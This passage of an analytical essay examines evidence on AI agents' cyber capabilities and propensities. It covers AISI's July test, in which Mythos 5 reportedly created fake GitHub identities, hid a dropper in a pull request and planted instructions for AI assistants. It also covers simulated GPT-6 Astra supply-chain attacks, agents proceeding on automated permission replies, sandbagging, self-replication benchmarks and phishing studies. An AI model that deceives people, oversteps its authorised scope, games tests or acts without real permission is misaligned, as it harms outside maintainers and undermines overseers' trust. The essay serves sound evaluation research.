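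The denominator matters as much when comparing tests, because a rate of unsanctioned action on the internet means little unless it covers only runs that could reach the internet. The SC Media commentary reports that Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models reached real systems. That is about one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. The two rates are not directly comparable, since all 122 of AISI's runs had an open connection, while many of Anthropic's presumably had no route to a real system.

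### Were the results bound to happen?

Willison was surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing, not by the attacks that followed. The objection is that a tester has more or less arranged the outcome by taking a model built to be good at hacking, removing the filters, giving it internet access and asking it to break into something.

AISI replies that it deliberately chose these conditions to match those of a real attacker. It adds that such configurations have been common practice in frontier evaluations, and that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. It concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but says it had not expected anything this extensive and severe. It also warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

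Parts of this reply are weak. If the practice was unsafe, other evaluators doing the same doesn't justify it. AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but no comparable barrier protected people outside it. The lack of breakout attempts is only limited reassurance, because an agent with an open internet connection has little reason to break out. It is also not obvious that cyber tests need the live internet. After its own incidents, OpenAI moved frontier training offline in October and built a substitute from stored web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Tests like AISI's could still be exceptions, but the tester would have to show why a particular test needs the connection.

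But the behaviour appeared in only two of the seven models, and it should have appeared in all of them if open access and missing filters were enough to produce it. The comparison is imperfect because some of the five unnamed models may have lacked the skill to mount such an attack, and the faulty prompt affected only some runs. Still, 44 runs had no unsanctioned actions, which suggests that permissive conditions made the conduct possible but not inevitable. Willison was also writing on 5 August, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were already public, so the attacks were easier to expect than when AISI designed the test. His objection succeeds against AISI's containment and against applying the 21 percent figure to ordinary customers, but it doesn't remove the need to explain the model's conduct.

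### What AISI changed

By 1 October, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had made the three changes it promised in August, which covered internet access, monitoring and test design. It called this the first phase of the work.

The design change is the most general of the three. Under it, testers assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, and they limit in advance how far it could get. AISI writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

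If the network blocks GitHub, the safety of GitHub's users no longer depends on whether the agent understood that GitHub was out of bounds. Such a network would also have prevented AISI from discovering what Mythos 5 did, so the institute has to look for this conduct in other ways. AISI's blog post of 28 September reports unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. A simulation has no real outside accounts, so an action there can only be unsanctioned relative to the scenario's limits. A rate from a simulation therefore does not measure quite the same thing as the rate from July.

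Two months after the October post, AISI reported a router fault in Zero Energy, which suggests that AISI's promised checks on the tasks themselves still miss some faults. The router fault made the task easier instead of making it seem impossible, and its effects stayed inside the range.

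## Capability: what a fake identity or a piece of malware shows a model can do

Mythos 5's ability to write the pull request does not depend on whether AISI had authorised it. Judging capability requires knowing how far the agent got, and a phrase such as "AI-written malware" can mean anything from a page of code that nobody has run to a successful attack.

### Five grades of result

It helps to sort results into five grades, which apply to fake identities and malicious code alike:

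- *Written*: the model has produced a persona's name, history and messages, or the source code of a malicious program.
- *Working*: the persona is coherent, or the code runs and does what it is for.
- *Accepted*: a real service or person treats the persona as genuine, or installs, merges or runs the code.
- *Undetected*: the persona or the code gets past somebody who is looking for fakes or malware.
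- *Effective*: the attacker gets what the attack was for, such as a password, a payment or a flag.

The steps between grades are not equal in size. Writing malware shows at least some knowledge of programming, but writing a persona shows almost nothing, because any chatbot can write "Laura Finch, network engineer". A grade also does not always require the one before it. For example, a hurried maintainer could merge a dropper that never runs because it contains a typing error.

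Suppose a tester asks a model for a persona and receives three convincing paragraphs about Laura Finch's career. The request doesn't weaken the result as evidence of capability. But the result shows only that the model can write a coherent persona, because nobody has tried to use Laura Finch for anything. If the tester supplied her employer and career history, the tester also did part of the work.

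### How far the July attack got

| Grade | The identities (miraholt31 and lbrandt-dev) | The code concealed in the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Yes | Yes, in three versions |
| Working | Mostly, though the story changed under challenge | Earlier versions probably; the last one only inside the range |
| Accepted | Yes, by GitHub and by people in the discussion | No, the maintainer refused it |
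| Undetected | Unclear | No |
| Effective | No | No |

The fake identities were more successful than the malicious code. SC Media reports that the agent used Tor and other proxy services to help it create GitHub accounts, and GitHub accepted them. Demir thought both were real people. Their main weakness was inconsistency, because miraholt31's later excuse about private testing amounted to admitting that the earlier denial was false.

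It is harder to say whether the fake identities went undetected, because nobody seems to have been looking for them. Demir was examining the code, and he could show that it was malware without knowing who had written it. GitHub suspended the account from another Mythos 5 run, but SC Media attributes this to the malicious repositories the agent had created there.

The evidence that the code worked varies in strength. For the dropper in the pull request, it consists of AISI's judgement that earlier versions could have compromised real users and Demir's finding after he ran it. The evidence is more direct for the script that the agent told AI assistants to run, using hidden instructions on myPhotos. According to the extracts that Willison reproduces, this script briefly gave the agent access to a suspicious user's sandbox. So at least one of the agent's malicious programs worked on an outsider's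 machine, though in an environment meant to contain it. Dependabot ran the package files from the other run, but this barely counts as acceptance because running untrusted code is its job.

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A less careful maintainer might have merged the same code, so whether something is accepted, undetected or effective depends on the opponent as well as the model. Anyone who claims that an agent "can get malware into open-source projects" should specify which projects and how carefully their maintainers review code.

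### When one success is enough

A model can do something if there are conditions under which it does it, so one genuine case is enough to prove the capability. Later failures do not disprove it, but they are evidence of how reliable the model is, which is often more important when deciding how worried to be.

AISI found models cheating in its cyber evaluations, for example by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, or probing the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer. An agent that gets the flag in one of these ways has shown some skill, but not the one the task was supposed to measure. AISI's results also suggest that models' own accounts of whether they did anything prohibited are unreliable, so asking the agent afterwards does not solve the problem.

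*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that agents write a lot of code during a security test, to probe the target and try out attacks, and that this code has flaws of its own. An agent may report a vulnerability that it introduced a few steps earlier, or miss one that it accidentally repaired. Either way, the score reflects the agent's own code as much as the target.

If neither of these things has happened, an exploit inside an authorised range is sound evidence of capability. GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations reached no real software, but they show its capability as well as real attacks of the same difficulty would. However, a range with no defenders can't show whether an attack would go undetected.

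For a test to show a skill, success must also be unlikely without it. Hardly anyone retrieves a flag by luck, but some people will click on almost any link, so deceiving one person is much weaker evidence of skill than capturing one flag. Researchers need a comparison group to measure deception.

### Experiments on deceiving people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving something away, and spear phishing emails target a particular person. The researchers recruited the volunteers mostly around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing. They then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked on the link.

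One group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had adapted until email programs stopped blocking it. Another received an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an agent using GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an individual message. In one of these two groups, a human could improve the result. The web research produced accurate and useful information in 88 percent of cases and an inaccurate profile for 4 percent of the participants.

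An earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had compared GPT-4's emails with ones that people wrote by following the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a phishing email credible. The share of recipients who clicked in each experiment was as follows:

| Type of email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing (control group) | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
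| Written by people with phishing expertise or rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help or rules | 43–81% | 56% |

In the control group, about 12 percent of people clicked on adapted spam, so a single click is weak evidence that a system can deceive people. The automated system got clicks from 54 percent. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the system could deceive people in 2024.

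Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the AI performed on a par with human experts, but this conclusion is less well supported. With about 25 people per group, a 54 percent click rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The experts also wrote one email for their entire group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person. The result shows that cheap, individually tailored emails can match a well-made general one, which is worrying, but it does not compare two writers with the same information. Human experts had also written the prompt templates, using established persuasion techniques, so "fully automated" describes how the campaign was run, not how it was designed.

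The AI emails did better in the second experiment than in the first, while the human and generic emails did much worse. The AI emails drew level with the human ones at least as much because the human figure fell as because the AI figure rose. The two experiments also used different participants and emails, so the table alone doesn't show that AI caught up with people in a year.

A click is also only a beginning. In the 2024 experiment the link led to a survey, so the emails were accepted without being effective in the sense of obtaining a password or money. They might not have fared well against somebody on the lookout either. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a collection of 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, it identified 97 percent of the phishing and raised no false alarm. (Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to promise much. A filter that wrongly blocked 15 percent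 of honest mail would have about a one in twenty chance of doing as well.)

Both experiments tested single messages, so their click rates are weak evidence of the skill the agent needed in July. It had to use two accounts to answer objections in public over many hours, and keep the two accounts' stories consistent.

### Agreeing to write malware and writing malware that works

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested whether half a dozen major chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Grok produced one, with a warning that it "should not be used in real-world scenarios". The reporters then worked with Heiding to test some of the emails on about 100 older volunteers. They needed this second test because a chatbot's agreement to write a scam doesn't show whether the scam is any good. The same is true of malware, but its quality is easier to measure because a tester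 can run the code.

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, built a benchmark around this difference. In its simplest part, they gave coding agents an empty workspace and 182 requests for malicious programs, and tried seven models from five families. They then judged each response in four stages:

| Stage | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| The agent agreed to help | 61% |
| The result was harmful in intent or function | 58% |
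| The code was free of syntax errors | 52% |
| The code ran to completion without errors | 27% |

When the agent agreed to a request, it produced a program that ran less than half the time. Counting only refusals would therefore have put the danger at more than twice the level found by running the code. The judging seems sound. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the agent had agreed and whether the result was harmful, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. They also checked 50 of the verdicts on whether the code ran and found no mistakes.

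But a program can run to completion without working. One that is supposed to record keystrokes could record nothing and still finish without an error. The test may also have counted as failures some programs that would work elsewhere, because the researchers ran them in isolated containers, where malware that has to contact an outside server could fail. So 27 percent is a rough measure of how much of this code worked, and it may be too high or too low.

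A malicious program that does not run is good evidence that the model was willing to write it, and shows that the model could produce something of the right general form, but it is poor evidence that the model can't write working malware. About half of the error-free programs in the benchmark failed when the researchers ran them, and the cause of such a failure can be as small as a missing library, which a patient user could fix. The final dropper in the July attack is an extreme case, since its dependence on the range is not evidence either way about whether the agent could write a dropper.

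In the benchmark's other parts, the attacker had already written most of the code. The researchers gave the agents either a single malicious file with a gap in it or an entire malicious project with one function missing. The stronger models agreed to fill the gap in the single file almost every time. Across the models, the result was harmful in about 71 percent of the single-file cases and 75 percent of the project cases, and 32 percent of the projects ran. These figures measure willingness more than skill, because the agent wrote only the missing part. If a finished project crashes, the fault may be in code that somebody else wrote.

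A model's willingness to carry out harmful requests can change when it runs as an agent, so a refusal rate measured in a chat window may not apply there. Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside an agent multiplied the rate of harmful results by 1.6 on average, because agents that had first refused often went ahead during later planning and tool use.

These results describe models from 2025 and earlier, and older figures are less useful. *MalGEN* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate 400 malware variants in 2024, of which 211 compiled into working programs. This result fairly describes what a cheap model could do at the time, but it is not evidence of what Mythos 5 can do.

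A coding agent can also produce dangerous code without being willing to do so. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), an attacker with access to a company's list of programming tasks splits a security hole into several harmless-looking requests and never mentions a harmful purpose. The researchers tested nine coding agents and recorded what each agent did with each request, whether an AI reviewer approved the resulting change, and whether an attacker could exploit the finished program. An agent that is fooled has written working, exploitable code, but the attacker planned the hole, so the result is not evidence that the agent could have devised the attack.

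Measuring whether a model can help malware avoid detection requires another kind of test. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers had language models rewrite ten existing malware samples that most antivirus programs detected, then measured whether fewer programs detected the new versions. They also compared the sequence of requests each version made to the operating system, to see whether it still behaved like the original. The easiest way to get malware past a virus scanner is to break it, so without this second check, a program that no longer worked would count as a success.

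### Identity checks and self-replication

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, is closer to what the agent did with its GitHub accounts than a phishing email is. AISI built it to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), get money and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and stay there. It might need an account with a financial company to get the money, so the tasks include passing the "know-your-customer" checks that such companies use to verify a new client's identity. Another task is to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

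AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60 percent.

The rise is steep, but the 60 percent figure is an average over quite different tasks, not the rate at which models passed identity checks. The leading models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and remain there. AISI simplified the tasks and warns that a model that passes them may not be able to complete the real versions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

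A persona that passes a simplified identity check counts as *working* on the scale above, but no bank has accepted it. The July identities got further because a real company registered them and real people answered them, but GitHub requires far less of a new user than a bank does. Neither result shows that a model could open a bank account in the name of somebody who doesn't exist.

An average over separate tasks also doesn't show how hard it is to complete them all in sequence. If a model completes each of four stages 60 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it will complete all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6 to the fourth power). Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested a whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Agents using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download,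 had to break into a machine and set up a copy of the model there. They gained full administrative control of the main target in 64 percent of runs. They then had to hand over to a second agent to do the copying, and that agent found the model files in only 26 percent of runs.

In a version of the test where each new copy had to launch the next attack itself, agents using one of the larger models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, produced a copy that answered questions in 2 of 32 runs. Those two successes show that the model could do it under the conditions of the test. Agents using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, took control of the machine in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a copy that answered, which doesn't prove that the model can't replicate itself.

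### Why failure proves less

A model that fails all 25 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as about 11 percent (at 95 percent confidence). With the 10 attempts per task that AISI generally uses, the limit is about 26 percent. An attacker may be able to try more than 10 times. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten of a tester's attempts, but a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. This matters most for attacks that are easy to repeat, such as phishing, and less where each failure alerts the victim, as it did on myNetwork.

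More attempts would help with chance but not with weak elicitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what frontier systems can do depends on their prompts and tools. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a success rate of 25 percent, the best scaffold needed about 13 percent of the text budget that an unimproved one used. A tester who had stopped before those two weeks would have recorded failures on tasks the same model was able to do.

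A refusal can look like a failure because a model that declines to write malware scores zero, as does one that tries and writes something useless. Palisade left refusals out of its percentages for this reason, and Saha and colleagues gave them a separate stage. When a developer reports a low score on a dangerous task, readers need to know whether the model was trying.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging". AISI confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, and can do it subtly. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models were doing it without being told to, and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search relied on what the models wrote down, and AISI accepts that they may have been sandbagging in ways it couldn't detect.

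A failure is still evidence that a model lacks a capability. It is stronger evidence when the testers have worked hard on the scaffold, given the model a generous budget, confirmed that it was trying and checked that the task can be solved. Failures at elementary tasks are also more informative. If a model can't write a program that compiles, testers can be fairly confident that it won't get a concealed dropper past a careful maintainer. But a model that fails only at the last of several stages, as the open-weight models often did in Palisade's test, could succeed with modestly better tools.

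Even a well-supported finding that a model cannot do something applies only to that model with the tools of its time, and in cybersecurity such findings soon go out of date. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold in a year. A developer who cites last year's failures to show that this year's model is safe is therefore relying on evidence about a much weaker system.

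## Propensity: how often agents do this without being asked

In December 2026, AISI ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Even allowing for a router fault that helped them, the two Astra models are plainly better hackers than Sol. But AISI had turned the internet off, so no agent could have written to a stranger or planted code in a public project, and the results don't indicate how often the models would do so if they could.

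Propensity is the rate at which an agent does something in a particular situation. How often a model invents a fake identity depends on the task, what the testers have told the agent, what it can access and how the work is going. No single rate covers every situation, just as a driver who never speeds past a school may speed every night on an empty motorway.

Whether an agent acted "unasked" is a matter of degree. Testers who never mention fake identities may still tell an agent to act as an expert attacker, tell it that earlier attempts failed, or answer its questions with encouragement. Any of these can raise the rate without being a request, so the description of the situation should include them.

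### What a capability test leaves out

One success can show that a model is capable of something. To measure propensity, testers have to leave the choice to the model and count how often it goes each way. AISI was testing capability in July and found the fake reviewer by accident. The finding showed that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers without being asked in at least one situation. The strangers were real people, and testers could not ethically have planned to deceive them.

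AISI could not tell from the July runs which features of that situation mattered. None of the runs included instructions about internet use, so AISI could not tell whether the lack of instructions contributed to the attack. It would have had to run the same task with and without them, often enough to compare the rates. But repeating the test several hundred times on the live internet would have put many more developers in the position of the myNetwork maintainer.

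### AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra

A simulation avoids that problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation that AISI developed from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity task on which earlier attempts had failed, in a simulated environment where somebody seemed to have left internet access on incidentally. When Astra wrote a command, another language model made up the output that the command might have produced, including any web pages, code repositories or replies from maintainers.

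Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes one attack. After reading a summary of the failed attempts, Astra proposed attacking a target outside the test. It picked a piece of third-party software, analysed it and wrote malicious code for it. It then submitted the code for review under fictitious identities it had created. It also sent in harmless contributions to win the reviewer's trust, and posted supporting comments from other invented accounts. The simulated reviewer approved the code.

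AISI tried two versions of the instructions:

| What the instructions said about the internet | Runs | Runs with the behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 499 | 60 | 12% |
| More explicitly out of bounds | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

This comparison was not possible in the July test, and it showed that the wording had a very large effect. The result supports AISI's suspicion that the missing instruction contributed to the July attack, although Astra is a different model from a different developer.

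AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to go out of bounds and found that Astra considered scope in its written reasoning in every one, yet often went on to attack targets on the internet. This suggests that Astra had not simply forgotten about scope in the 60 runs. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its actions by claiming that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it. The second excuse has some force when the instructions don't cover internet targets, but none in the two runs where they ruled the internet out, so those two are individually more serious than the other 60.

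The timing of an instruction matters as well as its wording. Anthropic tested this using the transcript of an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had taken one further step since the reminder, and in 40 percent when it had taken three.

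Anthropic found the same "momentum" when it replayed the July attack. This momentum doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because Astra received AISI's instruction before choosing a plan.

### Asking permission and not waiting for the answer

By AISI's count, Astra asked the user for permission to take certain actions in 81 percent of cases. The only reply was an automated message. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that this message told the model to use its best judgement. In 27 percent of cases Astra went ahead relying only on this reply, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

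These percentages probably describe a subset of runs that were prone to trouble, because 27 percent is more than twice the rate of the behaviour across the 499 runs. If both percentages refer to the same runs, Astra proceeded in about a third of the cases where it had asked.

A careful contractor would ask. A contractor who got an out-of-office reply and broke in anyway would have no defence. Being told to "use your best judgement" is a better excuse, because the client has delegated a decision. But clients can delegate only decisions that are theirs to make, and no client can authorise an attack on somebody else's software.

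GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked, and they attacked less often than Astra did. This evidence does not suggest that models that ask are less likely to attack. The value of asking depends on who is there to answer. A person watching the run could have said no, but an agent working alone overnight will get an automated reply or none.

### Why the September figures are higher

On 28 September 2026, after Astra's release, AISI published a comparison of three models in simulations of this kind. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Some of the conduct closely resembled what Mythos 5 had done in July. Astra used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified its code as malicious.

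Most of Astra's attacks came when the instructions left more room for interpretation. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. The article's headline, that Astra attacked "despite being told not to", fits only a small part of these results.

The figure for Astra is 29.2 percent here but 12 percent in the system card, and neither the card nor Help Net Security's article explains the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If AISI ran each model equally often, it would have needed at least 48 runs per model to get both 29.2 and 6.3 percent, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with only 48 runs, the 95 percent interval for Astra would be about 18 to 43 percent, well above 12. A looser definition is also unlikely to explain the higher figure, because the September figure counts only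 completed attacks, while the system card's description covers a range of malicious actions. A stricter count should have given a lower figure.

The remaining possibility is that AISI tested Astra in different situations, with another mix of scenarios, prompts or model settings. AISI knew that some conditions provoked Astra more than others, since it identified a subset of runs "more likely to elicit out-of-scope behavior", and comparisons between models are most informative under those conditions. Suppose Astra attacked at a rate of 29.2 percent in 41 percent of the scenarios behind the earlier figure and never attacked in the rest. The average would be 12 percent. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure Astra's general propensity.

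Attempted attacks are a better measure of propensity than completed ones, because completion also depends on the simulated reviewer and the agent's skill. Another model decides whether the reviewer falls for the trick, so the completion rate varies with how gullible that model makes the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have started attacks that it wasn't skilled enough to finish, in which case its 6.3 percent completion rate would understate how often it was willing to attack. Because the outcomes are simulated, a completed attack is much better evidence that Astra was willing to attack than that its code would have worked.

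### OpenAI's test ranks the models the other way round

OpenAI's own figures suggest that Astra is far more restrained than its predecessor, Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the launch announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0 percent for Astra.

OpenAI describes a test of this type in the system card. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag tasks, and planted a second flag in the machinery around the task, where the agent had no business looking. Reaching this decoy, or "honeypot", took real effort, about as much as one of the easier ExploitGym problems. With Sol set to its maximum reasoning effort, it mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did. It solved the assigned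 problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs and otherwise failed. (The 48 percent in the announcement may come from the same test at other settings, but the two figures need not be the same measurement.)

OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and reports that it did not create training exercises to match the test. Its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the zero is some evidence that the effect of this training carried over to the test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress the limits of this evidence. The test covers only two planted services during unusually hard challenges, and a zero there does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

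Sol therefore looks much worse than Astra in OpenAI's test but much better in AISI's. One reason may be that the tests invite different kinds of misconduct. In OpenAI's test, an agent that takes the planted flag is cheating, which is close to what OpenAI's training penalises. In AISI's simulation, an agent that goes through an outsider's software is still trying to reach its assigned target, and can more easily treat this as part of the task. The tests also count different things, since OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded. In either test, a model may also have acted as it did because it suspected that its environment was not real.

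The system card contains several other comparisons, which spread the two models' rates over a very wide range:

| Situation | What counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cyber task with a flag planted outside the target | Attack on the planted flag | 0% | 55.4% |
| Simulated cyber task, AISI's September comparison | Completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Office task that runs into a barrier such as "access denied" | Attempt to get round the barrier | 19% | 64% |
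| Simulated research task, run by Apollo Research | Falsified data labels | 0.17% | 36% |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | Action a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.063% | 0.135% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and four of these five rows support that conclusion. The exception is the row for the behavior most similar to what Mythos 5 did in July. For anyone worried about attacks on open-source projects, that row matters more than the other four.

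### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic built its own simulation, which reproduces elements of its incidents and AISI's. The agent gets a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that it can solve only by going outside the stated scope, onto a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The other Claude models ranged from 12 percent for Sonnet 5 to 39 percent for Opus 4.8.

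If each model had 150 runs, the 95 percent intervals are about 75 to 87 percent for Mythos 5, 24 to 39 percent for Opus 5 and 26 to 41 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of the three, and the other two are too close to rank from this test.

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs, many of them milder than the acts Anthropic counted. Anthropic's simulation uses an automated auditor, a model that plays the environment, tries to draw out bad behaviour, and can change the circumstances during a run. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In every severely harmful run, the model also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The 82 percent therefore does not show that the July runs understated the problem fourfold.

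The results depended heavily on the scenario. In coding tasks that an agent could not finish without probing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70 percent, although its 27 percent in the capture-the-flag test was among the lower rates there. In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, the only model that attacked was an experimental variant of Opus 4.8, which did so in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that variant in environments that encourage cheating. No production model attacked.

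Mythos 5 therefore has rates of 82, 59 and 0 percent in three Anthropic tests, each of which gave it a task it could not complete honestly. Anthropic has reservations about using these tests to rank models precisely, because the results depend on details of how the auditor works. AISI's simulations of Astra used a version of Petri, from the same family of auditing tools, so agreement between the two organisations' results is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

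### How precise the rates are

Even in a fixed situation, a finite number of runs gives only an estimate. The intervals here come from Wilson's formula. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95 percent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval is about 9.5 to 15.2 percent for AISI's 60 attacks in 499 runs, and about 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the 2 in 500 with the clearer instruction. These intervals are far apart, so the clearer instruction certainly reduced the rate in these scenarios, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. The observed rate fell thirtyfold, but because only two attacks remained, the data would fit a true reduction of anywhere from about sevenfold to more than a hundredfold.

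The clearer instruction could also have seemed to eliminate the attacks entirely. If the true rate under that instruction is 0.4 percent, there is about a 13 percent chance that 500 runs would contain no attacks. Smaller tests are more likely to miss rare behavior. In the research task in the table above, Apollo Research found Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have had an 84 percent chance of finding no falsification by Astra.

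The intervals show only how much the result might change if AISI ran the same scenarios again. They do not cover how much it might change if someone else wrote the scenarios, and the gap between 12 and 29.2 percent suggests that this change would be larger. If the 499 runs repeated a small number of scenarios, the effective sample is smaller than 499 and the intervals should be wider.

### From provocative tasks to ordinary use

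At a rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would carry out about 40 attacks over 10,000 tasks, or between 11 and 145 across the interval. A company that gave an agent 100 such tasks would have about a one in three chance of at least one attack at the 0.4 percent rate.

AISI's tasks were very difficult cyberattack exercises, with earlier attempts that failed, an internet connection apparently left on and the cyber classifiers off. Hardly any of a company's 10,000 tasks will look like that. The expected number of attacks is the number of tasks, times the share that put the agent in a situation like AISI's, times the attack rate in that situation. Other tasks would add an unmeasured number of attacks. If one ordinary task in a thousand resembles AISI's, 10,000 tasks include 10 of them. At the 0.4 percent rate, those 10 would produce 0.04 attacks, or one for every 250,000 ordinary tasks. At the 12 percent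 rate, for users who forget to mention the internet, they would produce 1.2.

The share of one in a thousand is invented. If the true share is one in a million, the expected number of attacks falls by a factor of a thousand. AISI's simulations estimate only the last of the three factors. Anthropic acknowledges, of its own test, that it does not know how often an impossible task or an ambiguous authorisation arises in real use.

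OpenAI instead started from ordinary work, taking 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation as it was and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated most of the tools. A monitoring model rated the results and flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's rate was about 6 per 10,000 tasks, with an interval of roughly 4.5 to 9.

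Those tasks are much closer to everyday work than a capture-the-flag exercise, but none of the flagged examples OpenAI gives involves a fake identity. In them, Astra took a secret token from a running service to read Slack messages, altered a safeguard on software deployment, wrote directly to a database after its attempt through the normal route was refused, and gave an automated helper broader permissions than it needed. The method is also poorly suited to detecting a fake identity, because each model produced only a single turn, while the deception in July unfolded over more than a day. OpenAI adds that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers, and treats the result as a signal about use inside the company. So neither the provocative simulations nor the ordinary replays measure how often Astra would invent people when customers use it.

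Provocative tests are most useful for comparisons. When AISI changed one sentence in the instructions, the rate dropped from 12 to 0.4 percent. The drop shows the effect of that change, even though neither rate describes ordinary use. Any customer who runs an agent with internet access can apply this result by stating in the instructions what the agent may and may not touch.

These tests can cover only situations that someone has thought of. AISI based its scenarios on past attacks, and it acknowledges that a full assessment would also require finding failures no earlier model has shown. Anthropic's testing before release had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, so until the incidents of 2026 it had no estimate of how Mythos 5 would behave in one.

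## Whether the agent knew the people and systems were real

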